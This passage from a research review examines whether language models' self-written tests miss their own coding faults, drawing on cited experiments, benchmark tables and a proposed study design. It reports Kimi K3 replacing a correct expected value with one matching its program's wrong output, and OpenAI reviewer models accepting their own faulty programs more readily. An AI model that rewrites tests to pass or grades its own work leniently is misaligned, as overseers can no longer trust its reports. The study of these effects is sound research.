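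More often, a model writes the expected outputs itself. A program needs a method that works for every input, while a test suite can expose a fault with one correct expected output. A model that chooses the wrong circle formula in a program might still work out that the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2.2, or it might apply the wrong formula again. None of these experiments asked the models for expected outputs, so they don't show which is more likely.

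Some faults that programs share may not affect the expected outputs in tests. On one contest problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 254 programs that used a correct but slow method. They ran out of time on large inputs because they repeated a step many times instead of calculating the result directly. A test with a large input, the right answer and a time limit would catch all of them.

Tests with correct expected outputs can also miss a fault if their inputs rarely trigger it. Each program with the circle mistake failed on about 419 of a million random inputs, so 200 random tests would catch it only about 8% of the time. This is why such programs passed the initial 200 tests, even though a reference solution had supplied every expected output.

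*Who Verifies the Builder?* says that when code and tests are based on the same misinterpretation, they fail jointly in the way Knight and Leveson studied. It leaves open whether a separate conversation is enough to prevent this or whether the test writer must also be a different model. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the answer depends on whether the inputs that programs get wrong are also the ones that test writers overlook or misjudge. Measuring this requires running model-written tests on the same model's faulty programs, because comparing programs with each other shows which inputs they get wrong but not whether the tests would catch those errors.

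## Whether a model's own tests miss its own faults

When a model's faulty programs pass its own tests, the model may have made the same mistake in both, or it may write weak tests that would miss faults in anyone's code. To tell the two apart, we need to run each model's tests on other models' faulty programs as well as its own.

### Faults and misses that fall on the same tasks

For a given task, let f be the probability that the model's program is faulty, and m the probability that the model's tests miss the fault if there is one. The probability of an undetected fault on that task is fm. Averaged over all tasks, it is

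P(faulty and missed) = E[fm] = E[f] E[m] + Cov(f, m)

E[f] is the average fault rate and E[m] is the average miss rate. The covariance, Cov(f, m), is positive if tasks with more faults also tend to have more misses. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for two programs failing together has the same form, with a second program in place of the tests.

Suppose that half of a model's tasks are easy and half are hard:

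| Tasks | Fault rate | Miss rate | Faulty and missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Hard half | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.18 |

Multiplying the average fault rate by the average miss rate gives 0.12, but the true rate of undetected faults is 0.18. The difference of 0.06 is the covariance of the two rates. Five out of six faulty programs come from the hard half, where the tests are weakest, so the tests miss 60% of faulty programs rather than 40%. With a prior of 0.7 that a program is correct and a false-alarm rate of 0.1, a program that passes would have a 0.84 probability of being correct at a miss rate of 0.4, but only 0.78 at 0.6.

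In this example, another model that found the same tasks hard to test would also leave 0.18 of the programs faulty and undetected. A test writer with the opposite strengths, missing 70% of faults on the easy half and 10% on the hard half, would leave only 0.06. A high rate of undetected faults therefore does not prove that a model is blind to its own mistakes.

### Separating blindness from weak test writing

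Here, a model is blind to its own faults if its tests miss them more often than we would expect, given its skill at writing tests and how hard the faults are to catch. For example, model A may write better tests than model B and have faults that are harder to catch, without either model being blind to its own faults.

| Share of faults missed | A's faults | B's faults |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by A | 0.30 | 0.20 |
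| Tests by B | 0.50 | 0.40 |

B's tests miss 40% of B's own faults, while A's tests miss only 20% of them. B's tests also miss 20 percentage points more of A's faults than A's tests do. Because the gap is the same for both sets of faults, it reflects B's weaker test writing overall rather than a particular weakness in catching its own faults.

Let M_AB be the share of B's faults that A's tests miss, and define the other three shares in the same way. A measure of blindness that allows for skill and difficulty is

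blindness = (M_AA + M_BB − M_AB − M_BA) / 2

For the table, the formula gives (0.30 + 0.40 − 0.20 − 0.50)/2 = 0. If each model's tests missed a further 10% of its own faults, the shares on the diagonal would be 0.40 and 0.50, and the formula would give 0.10. The formula removes the effects of skill and difficulty only if those effects are additive.

Models do seem to have recurring faults of their own, which is a precondition for their tests consistently missing those faults. Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve models and found that a single small one wrote 11 of the 34 programs in a group that mostly shared a fault.

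### An experiment in which models chose only the inputs

*Accepted but Wrong*, Chen and colleagues' study of software updates, provides the figures for such a comparison. The researchers built 73 tasks, most of them from documented changes in Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) and SQLite, a database. One change made a constant that used to appear as "Priority.HIGH" appear as "3". The model receives the old program, a requirement and an extract from the release note, and must repair the program so that it still meets the requirement.

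In the main experiment, a model repaired code by choosing among fragments the researchers supplied. This limits how far the results apply to ordinary programming, but it let the researchers run every possible repair on hidden inputs to find out which were wrong. The main results cover 52 affected tasks they had set aside for testing.

Before repairing anything, each model wrote up to three test inputs from the release note. The researchers ran the old program on the old software to get the expected outputs. These outputs therefore couldn't reflect the model's own mistakes, and its tests could miss a wrong repair only if none of the inputs exposed it.

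With the researchers' own extra input, the share of all possible wrong repairs that passed fell from 41% to 6.5%. On changes they added after first seeing this effect, it fell from 47% to 6%. When GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, wrote up to three inputs without seeing the program, the share was 7.0%, close to the researchers' result.

The models' own tests helped much less. The next table shows how many wrong repairs passed each check, out of 456 attempts per model and check.

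| Repairing model | Typical inputs | With own tests | With the researchers' input | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98 | 80 | 24 | 20 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71 | 47 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 49 | 30 | 7 | 8 |

Each model's own tests reduced its count, but no reduction was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The researchers' input produced a statistically significant reduction for all three open models, and adding the model's own tests made little further difference. The models could also see the added inputs while repairing, so the counts reflect both any improvement in the repairs and the effect of a stricter check.

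### Own tests against a stronger writer's

To isolate the effect of the tests, Chen and colleagues ran different tests on the same wrong repairs, which the models had made when they could see only typical inputs. Each of the three open models wrote tests that missed about a third of its own wrong repairs. GPT-5.6-luna's tests missed 17% of Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs, 8% of gpt-oss-20b's and 5% of Qwen3.6-35B's.

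Some of this gap came from missing tests. Qwen3-8B produced usable tests for only 30 of the 73 tasks, compared with 71 for GPT-5.6-luna. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison on just those tasks for which the repairing model had written at least one usable test:

| Repairing model | Missed by own tests | Missed by GPT-5.6-luna's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 2.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29.2% | 2.1% |
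| Qwen3.6-35B | 27.1% | 0.0% |

These results seem to show that a model's tests miss its own faults, and at one point the paper interprets them that way, suggesting that when a model misunderstands a release note, its tests are likely to reflect the same misunderstanding. In this experiment, the tests would have to do so by omitting something. A model that overlooks part of a change won't repair the program for it and has no reason to test it.

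But GPT-5.6-luna was also the strongest of the four models, so its tests might have caught more faults in any model's repairs. Even on these tasks, the models did not always write the same number of tests. Across the whole study, Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6 usable tests per task, counting only tasks where it wrote any, and GPT-5.6-luna averaged 2.6.

GPT-5.6-luna, the strongest model, also misread release notes. Each writer had to mark whether the old output was still required for each input it proposed. When the researchers discarded the inputs for which GPT-5.6-luna had marked the old output as no longer required, the share of possible wrong repairs that passed rose from 7.0% to 15.7%. The discarded inputs were disproportionately those that exposed the change, so GPT-5.6-luna had chosen useful inputs but misjudged what the program should do with them.

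### Every model's tests on every model's repairs

All four models wrote their tests from the same prompt, so Chen and colleagues could run each model's tests on every model's wrong repairs. They did this after seeing the main results, for the 21 tasks on which each of the four models had at least one usable test. The table gives the percentage of wrong repairs that each set of tests missed. Its last column covers every possible wrong repair, including those no model chose.

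| Test writer | GPT-5.6-luna's repairs | Qwen3-8B's repairs | gpt-oss-20b's repairs | Qwen3.6-35B's repairs | All possible wrong repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.0 (own) | 15.7 | 12.5 | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 14.3 (own) | 17.9 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.0 | 25.7 | 26.8 (own) | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 40.0 | 15.7 | 21.4 | 23.4 (own) | 7.8 |

On average, a model's tests missed 16.1% of its own wrong repairs and 18.7% of other models'. The difference equals the average of the blindness formula over all six pairs of models, so the table as a whole shows no blindness. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that a test writer's skill matters more than its independence, but they present the idea as a hypothesis for a future experiment.

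Leaving out GPT-5.6-luna reverses the result. On average, the three open models' tests missed 21.5% of their own model's wrong repairs and 15.6% of other models', so they missed their own more often by about 6 points. GPT-5.6-luna changes the result this much because its tests caught all of its own wrong repairs, while tests from two of the other models missed 40% of them.

One possible reason is that a strong model goes wrong mainly on difficult tasks, where weaker models also choose poor test inputs. Skill then matters more for some faults than for others, and the blindness formula no longer removes its effect. The formula could give zero or a negative number even if the models were partly blind to their own faults. But dropping GPT-5.6-luna isn't neutral either, because we would be making that choice after seeing the results, and it removes the strongest evidence that skill matters.

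The results for the open models are also mixed. Qwen3.6-35B's tests missed 23.4% of its own wrong repairs. Tests from Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, which both made more wrong repairs, missed 10.6% and 2.1% of Qwen3.6-35B's. A general lack of skill can't explain why these weaker models caught more of its faults than it did. Like Qwen3.6-35B's, gpt-oss-20b's tests were the worst of the four models' at catching its own wrong repairs. But Qwen3-8B's tests caught slightly more of its own wrong repairs than any other model's tests did.

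There are too few wrong repairs to settle the question. Each model produced 30 to 70, and because it made eight attempts per task, 30 could come from as few as four tasks. In the main experiment, all 22 of GPT-5.6-luna's wrong repairs that passed the typical check came from five tasks. One overlooked input on one task can therefore change a cell of the table by many points.

The figures are unstable even when the same model writes the tests again. A second set of tests by GPT-5.6-luna missed 2.9% of Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs and none of the other models'. Substituting that set lowers the average miss rate for other models' wrong repairs from 18.7% to 16.4%, almost the same as the 16.1% for models' own.

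### Why the comparison faults matter

The four writers seem to have been about equally skilled on these tasks, since their tests missed between 7.5% and 10.9% of all possible wrong repairs (last column of the table). Ghanem proposes dividing the rate at which a model's tests miss its own faults by the rate at which they miss faults from elsewhere. If "elsewhere" means all possible wrong repairs, the ratio is about 3 for both gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.6-35B, which would be strong evidence of blindness.

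But if "elsewhere" means the wrong repairs that other models chose, the ratio falls to 1.7 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.9 for Qwen3.6-35B. The mistakes that models actually make are harder to catch than the average wrong option, probably because they look more plausible. So if a study finds that a model misses its own faults more often than artificially planted ones, the reason could be that its own faults look more plausible, rather than that the model is especially bad at catching its own.

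The researchers later added fragments that gave the right result on typical inputs, and had two of the open models write new tests from a different prompt. The results cover all the test tasks, including those for which some writers had no usable tests.

| Tests used | Qwen3-8B's wrong repairs missed | Qwen3.6-35B's wrong repairs missed |
|---|---|---|
| The repairing model's original tests | 39.5% | 31.7% |
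| Qwen3-8B's new tests | 37.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B's new tests | 30.3% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6-luna's tests | 17.3% | 4.8% |

Changing the prompt Qwen3.6-35B used to write its own tests affected its repairs more than replacing those new tests with Qwen3-8B's. Switching to GPT-5.6-luna's tests made by far the largest difference for both models. This supports skill at writing tests as the main explanation, although a model's blindness to its own faults could still have a smaller effect.

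### When the model also supplies the expected outputs

The experiments so far could not detect a shared misreading of what the program should return, because the old program supplied the expected outputs. A further experiment in *Accepted but Wrong* was closer to ordinary use. Three of the models each gave four responses per task, and each response contained a complete program and one to five tests with expected outputs written by the model.

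| Programs that ran cleanly | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.6-35B | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 94 | 109 | 176 |
| Correct programs that passed their own tests | 33 | 56 | 153 |
| Wrong programs that passed the typical check | 25 | 47 | 17 |
| Of these, also passed their own tests | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Of these, also passed the researchers' input | 6 | 9 | 12 |

For gpt-oss-20b, 35% of the correct programs passed the model's own tests, as did 36% of the wrong programs that had survived the typical check. For GPT-5.6-luna, the figures were 87% and 88%. Passing these two models' own tests therefore added essentially no evidence of correctness beyond the typical check. Qwen3.6-35B did better, with 51% and 21%, so a pass raised the odds of correctness by a factor of about 2.4.

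The two results are uninformative for different reasons. The tests written by gpt-oss-20b rejected most correct programs, so many of the wrong programs they rejected probably failed because the expected outputs were wrong, not because the tests had found the fault. GPT-5.6-luna's tests usually accepted correct programs but caught only 2 of the model's 17 wrong ones.

The input that the researchers wrote caught only 5 of the same 17 wrong programs, so most of GPT-5.6-luna's faults were difficult to expose even for people who knew about the change. The model's blindness to its own faults could explain the remaining difference, but that difference is only three programs, and the model's wrong programs came from only nine software changes.

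Each model also wrote its program and tests in one response, and *On the risk of coding before testing* found that tests written after faulty code detect fewer faults. To distinguish that effect from a model's blindness to its own faults, we would need to have each model write tests without seeing a program, then run those tests on every model's programs.

### Repairs guided by another model's tests

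*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a coding agent's tests could miss its own mistake. A bug occurs only when a function receives an empty list. The agent overlooks this, repairs the function for non-empty lists, and tests only those, so the test passes and the bug remains. Cuadron and Gupta cite the paper for the claim that an agent's tests can share the errors in its code, but the paper's main experiments measure whether tests lead to better repairs, not how often the errors coincide.

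In *ExecCritic*, one agent writes tests from a bug report and the unrepaired code. The system accepts the tests only if the unrepaired code fails them, and doesn't change them afterwards. A second agent repairs the code and can revise the repair up to five times if the code fails the tests. The table gives the percentage of bugs that the repairing model fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects. Qwen3.5-35B is an open model, and GPT-5.6-sol is OpenAI's top model of that generation.

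| Source of tests | Repairs by Qwen3.5-35B | Repairs by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.2 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 57.3 | – |
| Qwen3.5-35B, trained to write tests | 64.1 | – |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 65.3 | 85.7 |
| Official tests | 69.4 | 89.7 |

Qwen3.5-35B's repairs got worse when it used its own tests and improved when it used tests written by GPT-5.6-sol. This difference alone could mean either that GPT-5.6-sol is better at writing tests or that it helps to have a different model write them. But the tests differed greatly in quality. Qwen3.5-35B wrote a test that the unrepaired code failed and the official repair passed on only 22% of tasks, compared with 88% for GPT-5.6-sol.

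The effect of training is clearer evidence that skill matters. After Tao and colleagues trained a copy of Qwen3.5-35B to write tests, its success rate on that measure rose to 62%, and its tests improved the untrained model's repairs instead of harming them. The test writer and the programmer still came from the same original model, so sharing an origin did not stop the tests from being useful. Training may also have removed some misconceptions the two shared, but the experiment didn't measure this.

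GPT-5.6-sol's tests added 4.2 points for GPT-5.6 and 4.1 for Qwen3.5-35B, in each case about half of the 8.2 points that the official tests added. If GPT-5.6's tests were especially likely to miss its own mistakes, they should have helped its own repairs less. However, GPT-5.6 had failed far fewer tasks before the repairs, and those were probably harder, so similar gains don't mean that the tests missed equal shares of the two models' faults.

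The main results do not include GPT-5.6's repairs with Qwen3.5-35B's tests, so we can't calculate the blindness formula. That result would show whether Qwen3.5-35B's tests also harm a stronger model's repairs, as we would expect if the tests are simply poor.

A model's own tests helped much less on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. They raised GPT-5.6's success rate by only 0.7 points, compared with 11.8 points for the official tests. Tao and colleagues suggest that these tasks require a wider range of behaviour than one set of generated tests covers. There would also be a large gap between the two gains if both agents misread a bug report in the same way, which the researchers acknowledge can happen.

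### Planted faults and unshared mistakes

Planted faults can be used to compare test writers directly, but they can't show whether a model misses its own mistakes. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services, and its own tests caught an average of 85.1% of 46 planted faults over five runs. Tests written by the same model in a fresh conversation caught 95.4%, and tests written by GPT-5.5 caught 85.1%.

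The best tests came from Claude Sonnet 5.5, the model that had written the services, which would be surprising if sharing a model were the main problem. But the faults came from the researchers and two other models, not from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The two separate test writers also differed in skill and effort. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used about 126,000 tokens per service and GPT-5.5 about 70,000.

Many errors in generated tests do not depend on the program being tested. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) examined 54 programs that passed an extensive set of trusted tests but failed the tests the model had written with them. The reference solutions also failed 53 of the 54 sets of model-written tests. One test expected 15 where the arithmetic mean was 8.

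Some of these tests may have relied on helper functions in the original program or on different assumptions about valid inputs, so they were not all wrong. Still, the model wrote the program and tests together, and they disagreed. A shared misreading would have made them agree. The sample can't show how often that happens, because it includes only programs that failed their tests.

*TestPrism* (2026) sampled 286 failed attempts by models to write tests. Half failed because the tests checked the result incorrectly, 35% because they didn't cover the relevant behaviour, and 15% because they didn't run properly. A lack of skill could explain all three kinds of failure, and misreading the request could explain the first two.

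In some individual cases, a model has misread a problem the same way in its code and its tests. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program by Kimi K3, an open model from Moonshot AI, for simulating how a material deforms. The model misinterpreted a material parameter in the same way in the program and in the tests' expected results. The program passed all of the model's own tests but failed four of five trusted checks.

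On a related task, the same model first wrote a correct expected value, then replaced it with a calculation that matched the program's wrong output. Both cases ended with passing tests and a faulty program, so someone who counted only the final results would classify both as blindness, even though the model initially had the right answer in the second. Neither case shows whether another model would have interpreted the task correctly.

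### An experiment that could settle the question

To separate blindness from skill, researchers would need natural faults from several models and tests from the same models, all for the same tasks. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Choose several models, including at least one pair from different companies whose tests catch other models' faults equally often.
2. Have each model write many programs for each request, and use a reference solution to sort them into faulty and correct ones.
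3. In separate conversations, have each model write many test suites from the request alone, with the same number of tests in each suite.
4. Run every suite on every program. For each pair of models, calculate the blindness formula on every task where both wrote a faulty program.
5. Replace the expected outputs in the tests with the reference solution's outputs, and run the tests again.

Including two equally skilled models avoids relying on the formula to remove a large difference in skill, which caused problems in the comparison with GPT-5.6-luna. Comparing models on the same task keeps easy tasks from being mixed with hard ones. The correct programs are needed to measure false alarms, since a suite that rejects everything would otherwise appear to have no blind spots. For a study of code review, Cuadron and Gupta collected 109 pairs of implementations from each of ten models, with each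 pair containing one wrong and one correct implementation of the same request. These pairs could serve as a starting point.

The last step, correcting the expected outputs in a model's tests, shows why the tests miss the model's own faults. If the corrected tests catch many more of them, the model had tried inputs that expose the faults but misunderstood what the program should return. If they still miss the faults, the model never tried such an input. *Accepted but Wrong* could examine only the second possibility in its main experiment.

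A reliable answer would take far more than 21 tasks. Suppose that tests miss 30% of faults, and that each task provides one faulty program and one test suite from each of two models. If the four results on a task vary independently, about 165 tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a blindness of 10 percentage points at the 5% significance level. Detecting 6 points, the difference among the three open models in *Accepted but Wrong*, would take about 460 tasks. Only tasks that both models get wrong count toward these totals. Writing more suites per task would reduce the random variation in each result, but not the variation between tasks.

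Researchers could also run the experiment on two versions of each request, one ambiguous and one with the missing details filled in. If a model's tests miss faults in its code because both rely on the same misreading of the request, the problem should mostly disappear when the request is complete. It should remain if the model tends to overlook the same inputs even when it understands the task.

The blindness formula measures only how much more often a model's tests miss its own faults than other models' faults. If every model reads "the same characters" as a request to check for anagrams, each model's tests will miss both kinds of fault equally often, and the formula will give zero. The experiment should therefore include tests written by someone who knows what the request meant. If those tests catch faults that every model's tests miss, the models share a blind spot, and switching between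 them won't remove it.

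## Coding agents that rely on tests they wrote themselves

A coding agent usually works in a repository, the folder that holds a project's files and the record of past changes to them. When it receives a request, such as a bug report, it goes through a cycle:

1. It reads the request and searches the files for the relevant code.
2. It edits the code.
3. It writes tests or short scripts and runs them, often along with the project's existing tests.
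4. It reads the results and returns to step 2 if something looks wrong.
5. It reports that the work is done.

The agent decides for itself when to move from step 4 to step 5. If its tests miss a mistake, the mistake stays in the project and the next request builds on it.

### Twenty requests in a row

Cuadron and Gupta created a benchmark, BOBA-Bench, to find out what happens when nobody checks an agent's work between requests. They searched the histories of 140 open-source Python projects for changes that came with new tests. They turned each change into a request and grouped the requests into 280 chains, each with 20 consecutive requests from one project. A language model, usually a version of Claude Opus, wrote each request from the developers' tests. Models from three companies then had to agree that the text covered everything the tests required.

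The agent handled each request in a new conversation, with no memory of the earlier ones, but the code carried over. After it submitted its work, a separate system ran the developers' tests for that request and all earlier ones. The agent saw neither the tests nor the results, and it received the next request whether or not the code had passed. A chain counted as complete if the final repository passed every hidden test. The table gives the results for five of the ten agents, in per cent.

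| Model | Requests completed | Chains completed | Chains with no mistake at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.0 | 66.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.2 | 53.2 | 38.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 73.0 | 51.2 | 39.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.8 | 44.2 | 33.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.2 | 39.2 | 27.5 |

On average, the ten agents completed 51% of chains, and only 39% without a mistake. A low error rate is enough to produce this result. If an agent that has made no mistakes so far has a 5% chance of making one on each request, it will finish twenty requests without a mistake 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

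New mistakes appeared in 8.6% of submissions, but the agents failed to complete 16% to 34% of requests. Most of the difference comes from old mistakes, because a request does not count as completed while a test from an earlier request still fails. Only 14% to 33% of the tests that failed during a chain ever passed again.

Agents' earlier mistakes also made later requests harder. For three models, the researchers compared attempts at the same request from two starting points. When the agent started from a repository that contained its own unnoticed mistake, 22% to 29% of attempts failed the new request's tests, compared with 6% to 14% when it started from the developers' correct code. Agents did only about one percentage point worse on their own earlier work that had passed the hidden tests than on the developers' code, so the quality of agent-written code doesn't explain the gap.

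### How much a passing run lowered the chance of a mistake

The agents ran tests before 97% of the 55,487 submissions that Cuadron and Gupta examined. But submissions that followed a passing test run contained a new mistake 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

The second figure includes submissions that followed a passing run, so a better comparison is with only those that didn't. The study reports that 59% of the mistakes followed a passing run, which implies that about 61% of all submissions did and that about 9.1% of the others contained a mistake. A passing run therefore preceded 61% of correct submissions and 59% of faulty ones, a likelihood ratio of about 1.04. Learning that the agent's tests had passed could raise someone's estimate of the probability that a submission was correct from 0.914 to 0.917.

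The tests may still have been useful, because an agent that finds a mistake usually fixes it before submitting. Suppose that 30 of an agent's 100 first drafts are faulty, its tests expose 20 of them, and it repairs all 20. It then submits 100 programs that pass their tests, of which 10 are faulty. We can't identify those 10 from the test results, since every program passed, but testing has reduced the number of faulty programs by two thirds. The BOBA-Bench figures show that passing is weak evidence that a finished program is correct, but they don't measure how many faults the tests caught earlier.

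The remaining mistakes were often in places where the agent had no reason to look. GPT-5.6-sol described the causes of 4,787 failures and attributed 28% of them, and 44% of the first failures in a chain, to edits that broke something that had worked. In most of these cases, the agent broke behaviour from an earlier request in the same chain. In another 14% of failures, the agent left out part of the request, and in 18% it wrote faulty logic or new code that the program never reached.

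In one example, the agent had to make several decorators work together on one Python function. Decorators are short labels that change how a function behaves. The agent searched the project's history for older behaviour to preserve and found that the decorators had first appeared in the latest change. It concluded that there was nothing to preserve and redesigned them. But that change was the agent's own work on an earlier request, and after the redesign, two of the hidden tests for that request failed.

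Cuadron and Gupta conclude that agents "test what they wrote, not what was asked". Tests of the new decorators could all be correct and still miss this mistake. Tests would also pass if the agent misread the task in the same way when writing the code and the tests, but the study did not count how many failures had that cause.

Some of the failures may not have been due to errors by the agent. A second model re-ran 1,733 doubtful cases and attributed 795 of them (17% of all failures) to a hidden test that was stricter than the request or conflicted with it. These attributions are only indicative, because two models assigned the same cause to just 55% of failures in an earlier comparison.

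### Test suites written from the specification alone

Cuadron and Gupta had four models write test suites from the specification without seeing any solution, so that they could examine the tests separately from the agents' work. Each model wrote eight suites for one request per repository. They ran each suite on the developers' correct program and on any wrong programs the same model had produced for that request.

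We can calculate the likelihood ratio of a pass from the results. For Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, it is 0.559/(1 − 0.130), or 0.64. The last column shows how far a pass would move a prior of 0.7.

| Test writer | Suites that passed the correct program | Suites that failed wrong programs | Repositories with wrong programs | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Belief after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
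| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 | 1.13 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 | 2.56 | 0.86 |

Taken at face value, the ratios mean that a pass from Claude Fable 5's or GPT-5.6's tests is evidence against the program, a pass from Kimi K3's tests is almost no evidence either way, and only a pass from GLM-5.2's tests is useful evidence for it. But the ratios are very uncertain because the second column of percentages comes from so few repositories. Holding the first percentage fixed and varying the second across its 95% confidence interval gives ratios of 0.56 to 0.79 for Claude Fable 5, 0.39 to 1.4 for GPT-5.6, 0.62 to 4.9 for Kimi K3 and 1.3 to 17 for GLM-5.2.

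The calculation also assumes that a suite passes every wrong program it doesn't fail, but between 11% and 24% of the suites could not run. If the percentages cover all suites, and suites that could not run count as neither passes nor failures, the ratios become roughly 0.7 for Claude Fable 5, 1.2 for GPT-5.6, 2.1 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. Only the ratio for Claude Fable 5 is below 1 under both assumptions.

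Claude Fable 5's test suites rejected the developers' correct program 44% of the time, but rejected the model's own wrong programs only 13% of the time. Weak test writing alone wouldn't produce this gap, because tests with badly chosen expected outputs should reject correct and wrong programs about equally often. We would expect the gap if the model based both the suites and the wrong programs on the same reading of the request.

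The result may have less worrying explanations. People wrote the correct programs and the model wrote the wrong ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of correctness from that of authorship. When a request leaves a detail open, a model may make the same harmless choice in its tests and its programs, while the developers chose differently. A correct program by Claude Fable 5 might then pass the model's own suites much more often than the developers' program did. The two percentages also cover different sets of repositories, since the model had produced wrong programs in only seven. Where a hidden test was stricter than the request, the "wrong" program may have been a reasonable interpretation of the request that the suite correctly accepted.

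The table is a reason not to assume that passing a model's own tests is evidence that its code is correct. It does not reliably estimate how well any model's tests distinguish correct programs from wrong ones, and it won't until someone runs each suite on both kinds of program written by the same model.

All four models' suites also rejected the correct program often, from 44% of the time for Claude Fable 5 to 70% for GPT-5.6.

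### Asking a model to judge finished work

Even if an agent's tests are unreliable, it might still recognise a mistake when asked to look for one. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review the 2,180 programs from their matched pairs of wrong and correct work. The reviewers did not know who had written the code, and they could write and run tests before deciding whether to accept it.

Seven reviewers were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, all from OpenAI, were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones. Across all reviewers, the verdict was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 92% of correct programs and 77% of wrong ones, so it was 1.2 times as likely to accept a correct program as a wrong one.

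Extra testing didn't solve the problem. The reviewers' tests ran successfully in 94% to 98% of reviews, but they failed the incorrect program and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

The OpenAI models judged their own programs much more generously than other models' programs, even when the author's identity was hidden. The ranges below cover the three models.

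| Reviewers' verdict | On their own programs | On other models' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a wrong program | 68–82% | 37–52% |
| Rejected a correct program | 14–34% | 45–61% |

The reviewers were more lenient with their own programs by nearly the same amount whether the programs were faulty (the first row) or correct. They seem to have applied a lower standard to familiar code, rather than to have been less able to find faults in it. The likely cause is again a shared reading of the request, because a reviewer will accept a program that matches its reading and reject one that doesn't, whether or not that reading is correct.

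### One message from outside

A person who uses the finished software may notice that something is wrong without knowing why. Cuadron and Gupta imitated such a user. Whenever the agent's work on a request failed the hidden tests, they told it only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the work before the next request.

This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59% on average. The gain ranged from 1 to 22 percentage points and was statistically distinguishable from zero for seven of the ten models. Agents that received a message repaired 28% to 60% of newly failing tests by the end of the next request, compared with 8% to 30% without one.

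The message contained no information about the fault, so the agents that repaired their work must have been able to find the mistake once they knew there was one. These agents had missed it earlier because their own tests had passed and they had no reason to keep looking, not because they lacked skill or were stuck on a misreading of the request. A fresh conversation about the same faulty code, without the message, did not help.

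Many mistakes still remained. When the researchers repeated the message up to eight times for GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of mistakes repaired rose from about 30% to 54–59%, with little progress after the fourth round. A single message that named the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of the message that didn't name them.

Repairs also had drawbacks. The share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked rose by 3 to 9 points, and each chain needed 47 to 294 more calls to the model. When the researchers introduced false alarms by randomly rejecting one correct submission in ten, completion fell by at most 2 points, because the agents almost always left the correct work intact.

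In this experiment, the verdict came from the developers' tests, which catch far more errors than a casual user would. Most users could therefore probably not achieve the full 8-point gain with such a brief message, though a user who describes what went wrong gives the agent more information.

### What agents' tests contain

BOBA-Bench grades the finished work, so it doesn't show whether the agents would have done worse without their own tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, using the 500 tasks, including bug reports, in SWE-bench Verified. They used a simple agent, mini-SWE-agent, which gives a model a command line and a suggestion to test edge cases but makes writing tests optional.

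They first examined existing records of six models that were among the best on this benchmark in December 2025. The last two columns are averages for solved tasks in which the model wrote at least one test file. An automatic check here is a statement that makes a test fail if a condition doesn't hold.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file | Tasks solved | Automatic checks per task | Printed values per task |
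|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% | 5.1 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% | – | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% | 2.9 | 19.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% | 7.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% | 3.6 | 15.9 |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many tasks as Claude Opus 4.5. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of tests, because the models differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 could also run the project's existing tests or try out code on the command line, and neither counted as writing a test file.

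More surprisingly, little of the "test" code tested anything. Every model that regularly wrote tests printed far more values than it checked. A printed value has no expected output, so the agent itself acts as the test oracle, deciding whether the value seems right after seeing what the program does. Models that see faulty code before writing tests tend to adopt its outputs as correct. Printed values could have the same influence, but Chen and colleagues did not examine how agents interpreted them.

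Between 52% and 60% of the automatic checks compared a result with one exact value, so the test was right only if the model had worked out that value correctly. Only 4% to 9% accepted a range or an approximate value, or expected a particular error.

### Telling agents to write more tests, or none

Chen and colleagues then told two models to write at least one new test file per task, and told two others, which normally wrote many, not to write any. The second column gives the share of tasks on which the model changed its behaviour as instructed.

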